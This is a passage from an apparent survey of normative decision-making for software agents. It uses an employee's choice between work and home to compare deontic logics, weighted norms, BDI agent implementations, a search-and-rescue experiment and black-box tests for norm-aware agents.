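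Causal arrows would help Alice too. In QDT, she expected to lose her job whatever she did, because she was at home when she deliberated. With an arrow from "Alice goes to work" to "Alice keeps her job", her choice would change whether she expects to keep it.

Pearl applies the theory only to prudent "oughts", which concern avoiding danger, and sets aside those that come from morality or other people's expectations. The title of an earlier version, Pearl's *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation*, reflects this limit. Alice's duty to her employer would count only through its consequences, as it does for Jensen. Pearl also argues that deontic logicians were wrong to study "ought" in isolation from belief, action and causation, and that few of their principles hold once a model includes all of these. One that does hold is that if you ought to do A, it is false that you ought not to do A. The theory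 can therefore recommend one of Alice's two conflicting duties, but it can't record that she has both.

### Merging separate rankings

Pearl's agent starts with a single utility ranking, but a designer may start with several. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) extends the BDI model to represent desires, obligations and norms explicitly and separately from goals. If each of these three gives a separate ranking of the agent's options, the designer needs a way to merge the rankings.

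Majority comparison seems a fair method. The agent prefers one option to another if most of the sources rank it higher. Suppose Alice can rest at home, look after her sister's child or go to work, and the sources are her desires, her obligations and the custom at her office. Her desires rank rest first, childcare second and work last. Her obligations rank childcare first, because her promise to her sister binds her more than her contract does, and rest last, because resting would break both. Office custom ranks work first, then rest, then childcare, because her colleagues forgive a tired person who stays in bed more readily than one who misses work to babysit.

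| Source | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Rest | Child | Work |
| Obligations | Child | Work | Rest |
| Norms | Work | Rest | Child |

Desires and norms both rank resting above the child, desires and obligations rank the child above work, and obligations and norms rank work above resting. Every option loses to another by two to one, so Alice has no best option, even though each source ranks the options consistently. Scoring two points for first place and one for second doesn't settle it either, because all three options tie at three points.

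Ranking the sources removes the cycle. If obligations come first, Alice looks after the child, and the other two sources matter only if her obligations leave a tie. Hajnal Andréka, Mark Ryan and Pierre-Yves Schobbens studied a general form of this rule in 2002. An option x ranks at least as high as y if each source either ranks x at least as high as y or is overruled by a higher-priority source that ranks x strictly above y. The designer may leave some sources unranked against each other and use the same source in several places in the priority order.

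They proved that priority rules of this form are the only ones that meet conditions similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow set for voting:

- the merged ranking of two options depends only on how the sources rank those two;
- it depends on the pattern of preferences and not on what the options are;
- if some sources are indifferent and the rest agree, the merged ranking follows the rest;
- if every source's ranking is transitive, so is the merged one.

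Majority comparison fails the last condition, and scoring by place fails the first, because adding an option can change the points of the others.

The theorem allows the designer to give the sources equal priority, but then any disagreement between them leaves two options incomparable. In Alice's case, all three options are incomparable with each other. A designer who wants a complete ranking without a fixed priority has to use more information than the order of the options. The next table gives each option a strength that agrees with the rankings above.

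| Option | Desires | Obligations | Norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Child | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Work | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Comparing totals can't produce a cycle, because they are numbers. Here Alice looks after the child, mainly because she would like that nearly as much as resting, which the rankings alone could not show.

### An adjustable degree of morality

Emiliano Lorini lets the balance between desire and morality vary between agents. Lorini's *On the logical foundations of moral agency* distinguishes desires from moral values. *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini 2021) models how values shape preferences, so an agent that acquires a new value also changes its preferences.

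*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) makes the balance between an agent's desires and values adjustable. The designer sorts the values into priority levels, and a number called the degree of morality determines where the desires rank among them. The lower the number, the higher the desires rank. With two levels of values, there are three possible settings. For example, if Alice values safety first and going to work second, her desires can rank above both, between them, or below both.

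| Degree of morality | Order | On an ordinary day | If staying at home is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, work, desires | Goes to work | Goes to work |
| 2 | Safety, desires, work | Stays at home | Goes to work |
| 1 | Desires, safety, work | Stays at home | Stays at home |

For many practical applications, the paper recommends limiting the settings so that a robot's goals cannot override its safety values. Here, that would exclude the last row. Choosing a degree is more flexible than choosing between "social" and "selfish", but the setting still produces a strict order. At degree 2, the slightest wish to stay at home outweighs any amount of duty to go to work.

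### Adding up broken norms

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* gives each norm a positive whole-number weight and has the agent choose the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the example of an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. A norm of weight 1 requires the car to move right, but a norm of weight 2 forbids this if there is a cyclist on that side. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

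| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car compares the worst cases that its beliefs allow, so it doesn't move. If there is no cyclist, this decision is wrong given the facts, and the emergency vehicle waits unnecessarily. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider the best case unrealistic, and they reject the average because the possibilities may not be equally likely.

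Worst-case reasoning makes the car insensitive to probability, so it would stay put even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million. But the weights in this example only have to be in the right order. If the designer gave the car probabilities and kept the same weights, moving right would carry an average penalty of 2p, where p is the chance of a cyclist. The car would then move right whenever p was below one half. To stop it from moving right at a one per cent chance, the designer would have to raise the cyclist's weight above 100.

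The decision that is best according to the agent's beliefs is guaranteed to be best according to the facts if the problem is both local and truthful. A problem is local if the agent's beliefs settle which norms exist, when they apply and whether a decision breaks them. It is truthful if every belief the agent has about a fixed fact is correct, though the agent may have no belief about some fixed facts. The guarantee also assumes that every decision open to the agent is consistent with the facts and the norms.

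Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the car's norms to make its problem local. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. Since it can't rule one out, moving right breaks a norm and staying put breaks none, whether or not a cyclist is there. The two standards now agree, but only because the designer has changed what counts as a violation. The emergency vehicle still has to wait, even if the cycle lane is empty. A car that never checked its mirror would violate neither norm by staying put, so the designer would need a further norm requiring it to look.

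For local problems, a program can find the best decision with a solver for weighted partial MaxSAT. This is the problem of satisfying a set of hard conditions while breaking soft conditions of the lowest possible total weight. The translation has four steps:

1. Make each proposition that the agent controls a variable, and enter any limits on its decisions as hard conditions.
2. For each norm, write down when the agent would violate it, and replace everything its beliefs settle with "true" or "false". Only its own decisions remain as variables.
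3. Add a new variable for each norm and a hard condition that makes it true exactly when the agent violates the norm.
4. Add a soft condition that this variable is false, with the weight of the norm.

For the rewritten car norms, the violation of the duty to move becomes "false", and the violation of the ban becomes "the car moves right". The solver therefore keeps the car where it is, with a total penalty of 0. The translation takes polynomial time, although solving MaxSAT can be slow in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the translation and test how it scales.

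Weights also work well for contrary-to-duty obligations. If Alice's duty to go to work has weight 4 and her duty to ring when absent has weight 1, the penalty for staying at home is 4 if she rings and 5 if she doesn't. With any positive weights, breaking both duties carries a larger penalty than breaking only the first. The designer must not list both a conditional norm and the plain obligation it produces, because the program would count a single violation twice.

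### Adding desires and consequences

All the penalties in this problem come from norms, so Alice's wish to stay at home has no effect. A designer could enter the wish as a norm, but the program would then report a violation whenever she got out of bed. A clearer approach is to add soft conditions for desires and label them separately from norms. The solver treats both kinds alike, but the designer can still see whether Alice gave up a wish or broke a duty.

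Losing her job is harder to add. The problem divides propositions into facts that hold whatever the agent decides and propositions that the agent sets directly, along with its beliefs about them, and dismissal is neither. The designer could work around this by listing dismissal among Alice's decisions, with a hard condition that she is fired exactly when she stays at home. This makes dismissal certain, so a risk of dismissal would still need probabilities.

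Suppose an agent's duty to go to work has weight 4, her wish to stay at home 6, and her wish to keep her job 20.

| Decision | Cost if nobody punishes absence | Cost if absence means dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 4 | 24 |

Alice goes to work only under threat. If the designer raised the weight of the duty to 8, she would go even without a threat, so the duty would affect her decision independently of its sanction. Jensen's procedure needed an additional preference for compliance to get this result. With weights, the designer doesn't need that preference, but has to decide how many units of comfort a duty is worth.

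### Averaging over what might be true

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, evaluates actions by their average value instead of their worst case. This follows the linguist Daniel Lassiter, who compares "ought" to expected utility, with moral value in place of personal utility. The modeller assigns each world a natural number for its desirability. An agent ought to perform an action if no other available action has a higher average desirability across the worlds the agent considers possible after acting.

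The main example is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one saves nobody. If the agent blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner dies.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
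|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent ought to block neither shaft, although this is certain not to be the best action in hindsight. QDT gives the opposite answer because the best worlds are those where the agent has blocked the right shaft, which makes blocking either one tolerable and blocking neither intolerable. Maximin gives the same answer as Cignarale here, but it would still recommend blocking neither if that saved only one miner. Averaging would then favour blocking a shaft, which saves five lives in expectation.

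If the agent learns that the miners are in shaft A, it ought to block A. Cignarale's logic also has a conditional "ought", but the condition only has to be true after the action and does not limit which worlds are averaged. "If the miners are in A, you ought to block A" is therefore false until the agent learns where they are, though most people would understand the sentence differently.

A second example shows how one agent's knowledge can create a duty to inform another. A doctor can give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time. The doctor doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the doctor values the first drug at 50, the average of 100 and 0, and ought to give it. A colleague knows that the patient is allergic and ought to tell the doctor, because the doctor would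 then value the first drug at 0 and ought to give the second.

The figure of 50 depends on treating the allergy as equally likely to be present or absent. Cignarale makes this assumption throughout and plans to add probabilities. Without them, rare dangers count far too much. If the first drug worked for 70 per cent of patients without the allergy, its average would be 35 and the doctor would choose the weaker drug, even if only one patient in a hundred had the allergy.

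Equal weights also make the answer depend on how finely the designer divides the worlds. Suppose blocking neither shaft saves six miners, which beats the average of five for blocking either one. If the designer distinguishes two parts of shaft A where the miners might be, there are two worlds for A and one for B. Blocking A then averages 6.7 and wins, even though there is no new evidence about where the miners are.

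The desirability values apply to whole worlds and are the same for all agents, so the logic does not separate Alice's desires from her duties. Her designer would have to combine the two before assigning the values. If several actions share the highest average value, the agent ought to do each of them, and Cignarale leaves the choice between them open.

### When weights behave like strict priorities

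A designer can make weights reproduce a strict order of priority by giving each motive a weight greater than the sum of the weights below it. Doubling the weight at each rank is enough. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the three lower motives add up to 7, so they cannot outweigh the top one.

This matters in the case that was a problem for BOID, where Alice's comfort ranks above a day's pay, a promotion and a colleague's goodwill, but she would lose all three by staying at home.

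| Weights of comfort, pay, promotion and goodwill | Cost of going to work | Cost of staying at home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 7 | Stays at home |
| 4, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 9 | Goes to work |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | Stays at home |

Comfort has the highest weight in all three rows, but in the second row the three smaller reasons together outweigh it. In the last row they add up to only 3, so Alice stays at home. With two more reasons of the same size, she would go to work.

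The imitation is fragile. If the designer added one more motive of weight 1 to the first row, the totals would tie at 8, so every new motive may require new weights. The weights also grow quickly, and with 64 motives the largest is 2⁶³, too large for a signed 64-bit integer. Probabilities also break the imitation, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 8 counts for less than a certain loss of 1.

Adding up small reasons seems right for pay and goodwill, but it can go badly wrong when safety is at stake. Suppose the designer of the autonomous car writes separate norms for yielding to ambulances, fire engines and police cars, each with weight 1. When all three approach together, the penalty is 3 for staying put and 2 for moving right, so the car moves right even though a cyclist is in plain view. If the designer had written a single norm of weight 1 for all emergency vehicles, the car would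 have stayed where it was.

Strict priority avoids this, but an agent that applied it to risks would let the smallest chance of breaking a safety rule outweigh everything else, and a car that did so could hardly drive at all. A sensible compromise is to make a few safety rules hard conditions with thresholds, such as "do not move right if the chance of a cyclist is above one in a thousand", and to weigh everything else. Hard conditions can also conflict, in which case the solver finds no solution, so the designer must specify a fallback.

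### Where the weights come from

Engesser and Ciabattoni leave the weights to the designer and suggest giving more specific norms higher ones. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) derives numbers from a ranking instead. It assumes that a society ranks its moral values without ties, converts each value's place into a utility, and adds up the utilities of the values that a set of norms supports. People don't have to supply numbers, but the conversion determines the trade-offs. For example, the same ranking of three values could be scored 3, 2 and 1 or 9, 3 and 1. Two norms that supported the middle value would beat one that supported the top value under the first scoring but not under the second.

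A designer can learn more by asking about risk. For example, the designer could ask the car's owner or a regulator how likely a cyclist would have to be before the car should stop yielding to an ambulance. An answer of one per cent would imply that endangering the cyclist is about a hundred times as bad as not yielding. People may find such questions hard and answer them inconsistently, which is partly why Boutilier wanted to avoid numbers.

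Researchers can also estimate weights from behaviour. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) describes a person's utility as the value of the material payoff plus a weight times how well the action fits the person's own norms. If someone gives up 20 euros to keep a promise but breaks it for 40, the weight they give the promise is worth between 20 and 40 euros. The paper reports that this formula outperforms similar ones based on social norms or on concern for other people's payoffs, but calls it only a first candidate.

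*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to language models by fitting a utility function to the choices that the agents make in simulations. One parameter measures how much weight an agent gives to choosing as if the other agent would do the same, a form of moral concern that the paper calls Kantian. Another measures how closely the choices follow the utility function, so an occasional choice that doesn't fit need not distort the weights.

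Such an estimate describes how an agent chooses, which may differ from how it should choose. If Alice's designer took the weights from her past behaviour, they would reflect even the mornings when she stayed in bed and later regretted it.

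## Running the decision inside an agent and testing it

A method for comparing options has an effect only when a program calls it while the agent is running. Alice's designer has to decide when the program should call the method, connect the method to the rest of the agent, and test whether Alice behaves as intended.

### Where in the cycle the agent chooses

Alice could face the choice at several points in her morning. During goal generation, she has no plan yet and chooses between going to work and staying at home. During plan selection, she has decided to go and chooses between the train and the car. During execution, she may have to repair her plan, for instance if her sister rings about the child when Alice is already on the train.

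BOID chooses between desires and obligations when it generates goals. So does the system in *Normative KGP Agents*, where the programmer writes priorities that determine which personal and norm-driven goals the agent commits to. This system extends the KGP ("knowledge, goals and plan") model, which Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues (2008) set out in full in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*. A KGP agent has separate steps for observing, revising its goals, planning and acting, and the programmer also writes the rules that order them. One agent may revise its goals before every plan, while another goes straight from observing to planning. If Alice's program skipped goal revision, she could read a message giving her the day off and still go to work.

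An agent that chooses a goal before planning saves effort because it plans for only one goal, but it has to guess what each goal will take. Alice may decide to go to work and only then discover that no trains are running and a taxi costs a day's pay. An agent that compares finished plans would know this before choosing, but it has to work out plans it will never use.

### Jensen's prototype for GOAL

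GOAL is a programming language for agents. Its interpreter tries a program's rules either from top to bottom or in random order. Jensen points out that the programmer therefore either fixes the agent's priorities in advance or gives it none.

Jensen wrote a prototype of the decision procedure in Prolog, a logic programming language that makes the ranked worlds easy to express. A GOAL agent can also hold the Prolog code in its knowledge base. The prototype stores each preference as a pair, such as "snow" and "not at work". It then ranks the worlds and builds Pref and Tol as the paper defines them. Given Alice's two orderings and the fact that it is not snowing, the prototype returns the decision "go to work".

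A GOAL agent can run this query, but it won't act on the answer unless the programmer writes further rules for each possible answer, which requires understanding the procedure. Jensen would prefer a new evaluation order for GOAL, in which the interpreter picks a rule that matches an option in Dec, so that the programmer would supply only the preferences and expectations. The 2013 paper leaves this change to future work. Its one query shows only that the code's result matches one Jensen had already calculated by hand.

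### Filtering out forbidden plans

A simpler approach is to remove every plan that breaks a norm. Kollingbaum and Norman's (2003) *NoA* describes an architecture in which obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow certain activities. They tried it on automated business transactions, where the parties need to trust each other to carry out contracts correctly. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, NoA agents have no goals of their own that could conflict with a norm. A NoA version of Alice would go to work because she would have no wish to stay at home.

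Her contract could still conflict with her promise to her sister. In a later paper, *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (2006), Kollingbaum and Norman describe how NoA detects such conflicts and reports them to the agent before it acts.

Filtering out less preferred options causes problems only when the preferred option fails. In *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, Padgham and Singh (2013) consider an agent that can fly or take the train. Flying is generally better, but not for trips under 500 km. Programmers often handle this by adding "over 500 km" to the conditions for flying. If the train then turns out to be full, the agent can't fall back on a short flight, because the program has ruled it out.

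Padgham and Singh instead give each plan a value that depends on the situation. In their example, flying is worth 5 by default, 7 if the airline has more than four stars, and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train is worth 3, or 8 for a short trip. The programmer must also choose how to combine values when several conditions hold. Suppose a five-star airline is flying a long route during an ash warning. If the program takes the highest value, flying scores 7 and the agent flies despite the warning. If it adds the values, flying scores −3 and the agent takes the train. A designer could handle norms the same way, lowering the value of a forbidden plan but keeping it available as a last resort.

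### Turning a norm into a choice of plans

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, makes breaking a norm one of the agent's ordinary plans, so the method runs in existing, unmodified BDI languages. In its example, an agent has to get to work and can walk, share a ride, drive or use public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine.

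The designer turns the ticket rule into a goal with three possible plans: buy a ticket, do nothing and risk the fine, or do nothing because the rule doesn't apply. The designer then links this goal to the public transport plan, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each plan has labels for whatever matters about it, such as "slow", "sustainable" or the price of the ticket, and the agent compares the labels using its preferences. Alice might buy a ticket, travel without one, or decide that the ticket makes walking more attractive.

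The label for the fine includes an estimate of how likely the agent is to be caught, so somebody has to update it if inspections become more frequent. Bans on outcomes are harder to handle than bans on actions, because ordinary BDI programs don't predict where a plan will lead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest banning the action that leads to the outcome, so "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". They acknowledge that the two aren't equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expired halfway through the journey would break the original rule but not its replacement.

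### Deadlines, priorities and penalties

Alice may be able to meet two demands by handling them in the right order. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) present N-2APL, a programming language that takes account of time. When an organisation imposes an obligation, the program adds it to the agent's goals with a deadline. The obligation's priority depends on how important it is to the agent to avoid the sanction. The programmer also states how long each plan takes and whether it needs the agent's undivided attention.

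The program considers the plans from highest to lowest priority. It keeps a plan that needs the agent's full attention only if the agent, working in order of deadline, can still finish all the plans already kept by their deadlines. It also drops any plan that would break a higher-priority prohibition.

| Task | Priority | Time needed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the child to the doctor | High | 2 hours | 12:00 | 9:00 to 11:00 |
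| Finish a report for her employer | Medium | 3 hours | 13:00 | Dropped |
| Sort out an overdue library book | Low | 1 hour | 13:00 | 11:00 to 12:00 |

If missing the report led to dismissal and Alice considered that worse than missing the doctor, the program would keep the report and the library book and drop the appointment. The program stops working on an obligation once it has dropped it as impossible to meet, because the sanction will follow anyway. The employer may well still want the report even if it is a day late, but Alice would write it only if a new obligation required her to.

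As in BOID, a high-priority task outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, so they use a weaker standard that a program can meet in time proportional to the square of the number of plans. In one of their examples, three plans have equal priority, and the agent can do either one of them alone or the other two together. Doing two is better, but either choice meets the weaker standard, so the result can depend on the order in which the program considers the plans.

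They also show that several restrictions in N-2APL are necessary. For example, a prohibition can't expire at a set time, because scheduling plans around such prohibitions would be intractable. A designer therefore can't write "no telephone calls until noon" as a single prohibition.

The 2017 framework adds up values instead. A plan is worth the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it breaks. The main example concerns an earthquake, after which running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock costs 5. Failing to stop the water supply within two units of detecting poison costs 10. The program finds three plans:

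- run only the hospital, for 25;
- do both but break the shelter rule twice, for 25 + 18 − 10 = 33;
- do both and break no rule, for 43.

The agent chooses the last of these. If it were unavailable, the agent would break the shelter rule twice for the sake of the camp, which a norm filter would prevent. The framework also detects conflicts from the plans, so one plan may still achieve two goals at different times even if they can't hold at once.

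Each norm in this framework takes effect when the agent itself performs a certain action. The agent has to detect a shock before it can evacuate people for the camp, but nothing in the example rewards it for testing the water. If it never tests the water, the duty to stop the supply never arises. A designer who wanted safe water would have to make the test a goal or a duty. The implementation also cannot replan if something, such as an aftershock, interrupts the plan.

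### Agents that impose sanctions

All these calculations depend on the sanction the agent expects, and another agent may have to decide whether to impose it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a language for norms so that programmers can write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. For instance, an agent that misses a deadline gets a fine unless it is in an emergency. Another agent is then obliged to apply the fine within two seconds, and is removed from the system if it fails to do so.

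They apply the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt. Each filling station has one agent controlling it and another controlling its valve. If a bottle comes out too full or too empty and the valve agent's record is poor, the station agent orders the valve agent to correct its estimate of the flow. After three faulty bottles in a row, the station agent starts a cleaning procedure. A plant agent oversees the stations, and after five consecutive faults it can stop sending orders to a station or call a human to repair it.

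Yan and colleagues implemented the case study but report no measurements, and they leave experiments on the real plant to future work. The design works, but there is no evidence yet that sanctions make the bottles more accurate. The sanctions also work mainly as repairs. A clogged valve needs cleaning whether or not the valve agent wants to avoid it, and the agents that carry out the sanctions always obey. The study therefore covers how an agent chooses a sanction, but not how the threat of one changes a choice like Alice's.

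In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the response to disobedience depend on its type. Their design separates observing what an agent did from judging what kind of disobedience it was. The system sanctions trolls and gives them no say in reforming the rules, but it can treat other disobedience as a sign that a rule needs changing. An agent in such a system can't look up its penalty in a fixed list, because the penalty depends partly on how others interpret its behaviour.

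Running norm-aware agents gives better evidence of how they behave than published comparisons, which can be unreliable. For example, Yan and colleagues describe NBDI, a 2011 architecture, as selecting only desires that comply with its norms, but Winikoff and colleagues list it as allowing deliberate violations.

### A search-and-rescue experiment

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests five agent designs on 1,000 randomly generated rescue missions. Each mission has five victims on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and a user assigns the agent one of them. The agent has to pick up a victim within 45 time units and take them to a safe haven in the corner. It can carry two people at once. Five hazard zones, each four cells by four, lie at random places, and entering a hazard cell breaks a norm.

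All five agents use the same planner, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions. They differ only in how they change the plan while carrying it out.

| Design | Avoids hazards | Makes detours for other victims | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Deontic | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic (UD) | Yes | Yes | No |
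| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The deontic agent compares its next action with the alternatives. If that action leads into a hazard and another doesn't, it swaps the two and keeps the rest of its plan. The agents that make detours look for other victims within five cells and calculate what the utility would be just after a pickup. Utility is 100 for each person rescued plus 50 for each person on board, minus 100 for each death, minus the time taken and the exposure to hazards. If the result is higher than the current utility, they make the detour. The dutiful agent also checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

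Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every design under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still broke the norm. The table gives the share of missions in which the agent rescued its assigned victim.

| Design | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
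| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| UD | Relatively low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The deontic, UD and dutiful agents never entered a hazard in either condition.

#### Why obeying the norm helped only once

When hazards slowed agents down, the deontic agent, which followed the norm, did better at its assigned task than the amoral agent, which pursued only that task. Crossing a hazard zone in a straight line takes 24 time units, more than half the deadline, while going around it usually takes eight or fewer. The norm kept the deontic agent out of these zones, but the amoral agent ignored hazards and took the direct route.

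Without the time penalty, the direct route is also the fastest. The grid is small enough that the longest trip between two cells takes 38 moves, within the limit of 45, so the amoral agent could always reach its victim in time and get a perfect score.

The deontic agent failed in about 19 per cent of missions in both conditions, probably because some of the assigned victims were inside hazard zones and it obeyed the norm against entering them. If the zones are equally likely to fall anywhere they fit, they cover about 18 per cent of the grid on average, which is close to the failure rate. When hazards caused delays, the deontic agent did better than the amoral agent only because the latter lost even more missions by driving through the hazards.

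This suggests comparing the deontic agent with an amoral agent whose planner accounts for travel time, which the experiment does not do. Such an agent could go around a zone when that was faster and still enter one to reach a person inside. It should do at least as well as the deontic agent, so the norm's advantage over pure task-following depends on the amoral agent's planner ignoring travel time.

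#### What the commitment check added

The detours made the UD agent less likely to rescue its assigned victim. When hazards added no time, it did so in only 50.7% of missions, compared with 81.1% for the dutiful agent. Although the dutiful agent put its commitment first, it also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.540 per mission against 1.361. When hazards did add time, it had the highest average of all five designs.

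The utilitarian and UD agents did badly largely because they are short-sighted. A pickup adds 50 points and a five-cell trip subtracts about five for time, so they accept almost every victim within range. They count the assigned victim's death only if it happens before the pickup, and ignore whether the detour will make them too late for that victim afterwards. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that maximising immediate utility does not necessarily give the best overall result. An agent that added up the value of the whole mission, as in the 2017 framework, might have refused many of the same detours without any special commitment.

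Unlike the UD agent, the dutiful agent is also limited to one extra rescue per mission. The gap between 0.811 and 0.507 therefore combines the effects of the check and the limit. To separate them, an experimenter would have to run the UD agent with the limit and the dutiful agent without it.

#### What a designed world can show

In a toy world, an experimenter can remove one feature and leave the rest unchanged. Removing travel time showed that the deontic agent's advantage came from it, which the first condition alone could not have shown. Giving every agent the same missions also keeps any one of them from gaining an advantage by luck.

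Some of the results were nearly certain in advance. If the dutiful agent's check predicts travel times correctly, its detours can't make it lose the assigned victim, so it should match the deontic agent, and it did, to within one mission in a thousand. This match is good evidence that the program works as its designers intended, but weak evidence about how such agents would perform in other settings. A longer deadline or a smaller search radius would change the size of every gap between the agents' results.

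The experiment also can't show which agent is best, because it reports rescues and broken norms as separate numbers. The dutiful agent in effect ranks avoiding hazards first, its assignment second and other victims last. This ranking settles each conflict consistently, but the agent leaves a person in a smoke-filled area when it could have driven in. Whether that is right depends on why the norm exists. If hazards destroy vehicles, staying out may save more people later, but in this experiment the vehicle always survives.

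### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can test most agents without knowing how they work inside, by changing one thing at a time and comparing the agent's choices. This is particularly useful for agents built on language models. Agiollo and Omicini describe some that store their information about the world as text, with no explicit component for beliefs. Such an agent may have no list of rules to inspect, but the reviewer can still edit its text. Each version needs many runs because the output may vary.

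One test is to **vary the sanction**, starting with none and increasing it in small steps. The table uses the earlier weights, 6 for Alice's wish to stay at home and 4 for her duty to go to work.

| Sanction for absence | Cost of going to work | Cost of staying at home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Stays at home |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Stays at home |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Goes to work |

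Her decision should change only once. The row without a sanction is the most informative because it shows whether the duty has enough weight by itself. If no sanction changes her decision, the designer has probably fixed the order of her motives, and the reviewer should ask whether that was deliberate.

**Adding an irrelevant option** should not change Alice's choice among the original ones. The new option could be a way of getting to work that is worse than her current one in every respect, such as a slower and more expensive bus. Adding an exact copy of an option is also a useful test. If Alice is indifferent between home and work and picks at random, she goes to work half the time. If her list instead splits work into "work by the front door" and "work by the back door", she goes two thirds of the time, although nothing important has changed. Grouping equivalent options before the random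 choice prevents this.

The reviewer should reorder the rules and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Four rules have only 24 possible orders, so a program can try them all. For a long list, a random sample is enough. The reviewer should also shuffle the options and replace some propositions with their opposites, such as "fired" with "employed". For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent test is to reorder the sentences in its instructions. Some languages use the order of the rules to express priority, as GOAL does when it tries them from top to bottom. In those languages a change in behaviour is expected, but the programmer should be able to explain the position of each rule.

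One test lowers the probability of a disaster step by step, from near certainty to one in a million, while keeping the disaster equally bad. The agent should avoid the risk at first and accept it at some point, unless a safety rule forbids it. An agent that never accepts the risk may be considering only the worst case. If it accepts the risk as soon as the disaster is no longer the normal outcome, it is probably ignoring unlikely events. The reviewer should set the probability directly in the agent's beliefs, because random missions are a poor way to find rare faults. A fault that occurs in one mission in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 missions.

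**One test removes the preferred option.** Alice decides to take the train, and the reviewer cancels it. She should choose the best of the remaining ways to get to work and reconsider staying at home only if those are now much worse. The reviewer should run this check twice, once before Alice leaves and once when she is on the platform, because a program may handle the two cases in different parts of its code. Finally, the reviewer can remove every way of getting to work. Alice can then no longer fulfil her main duty, but she should still ring the office.
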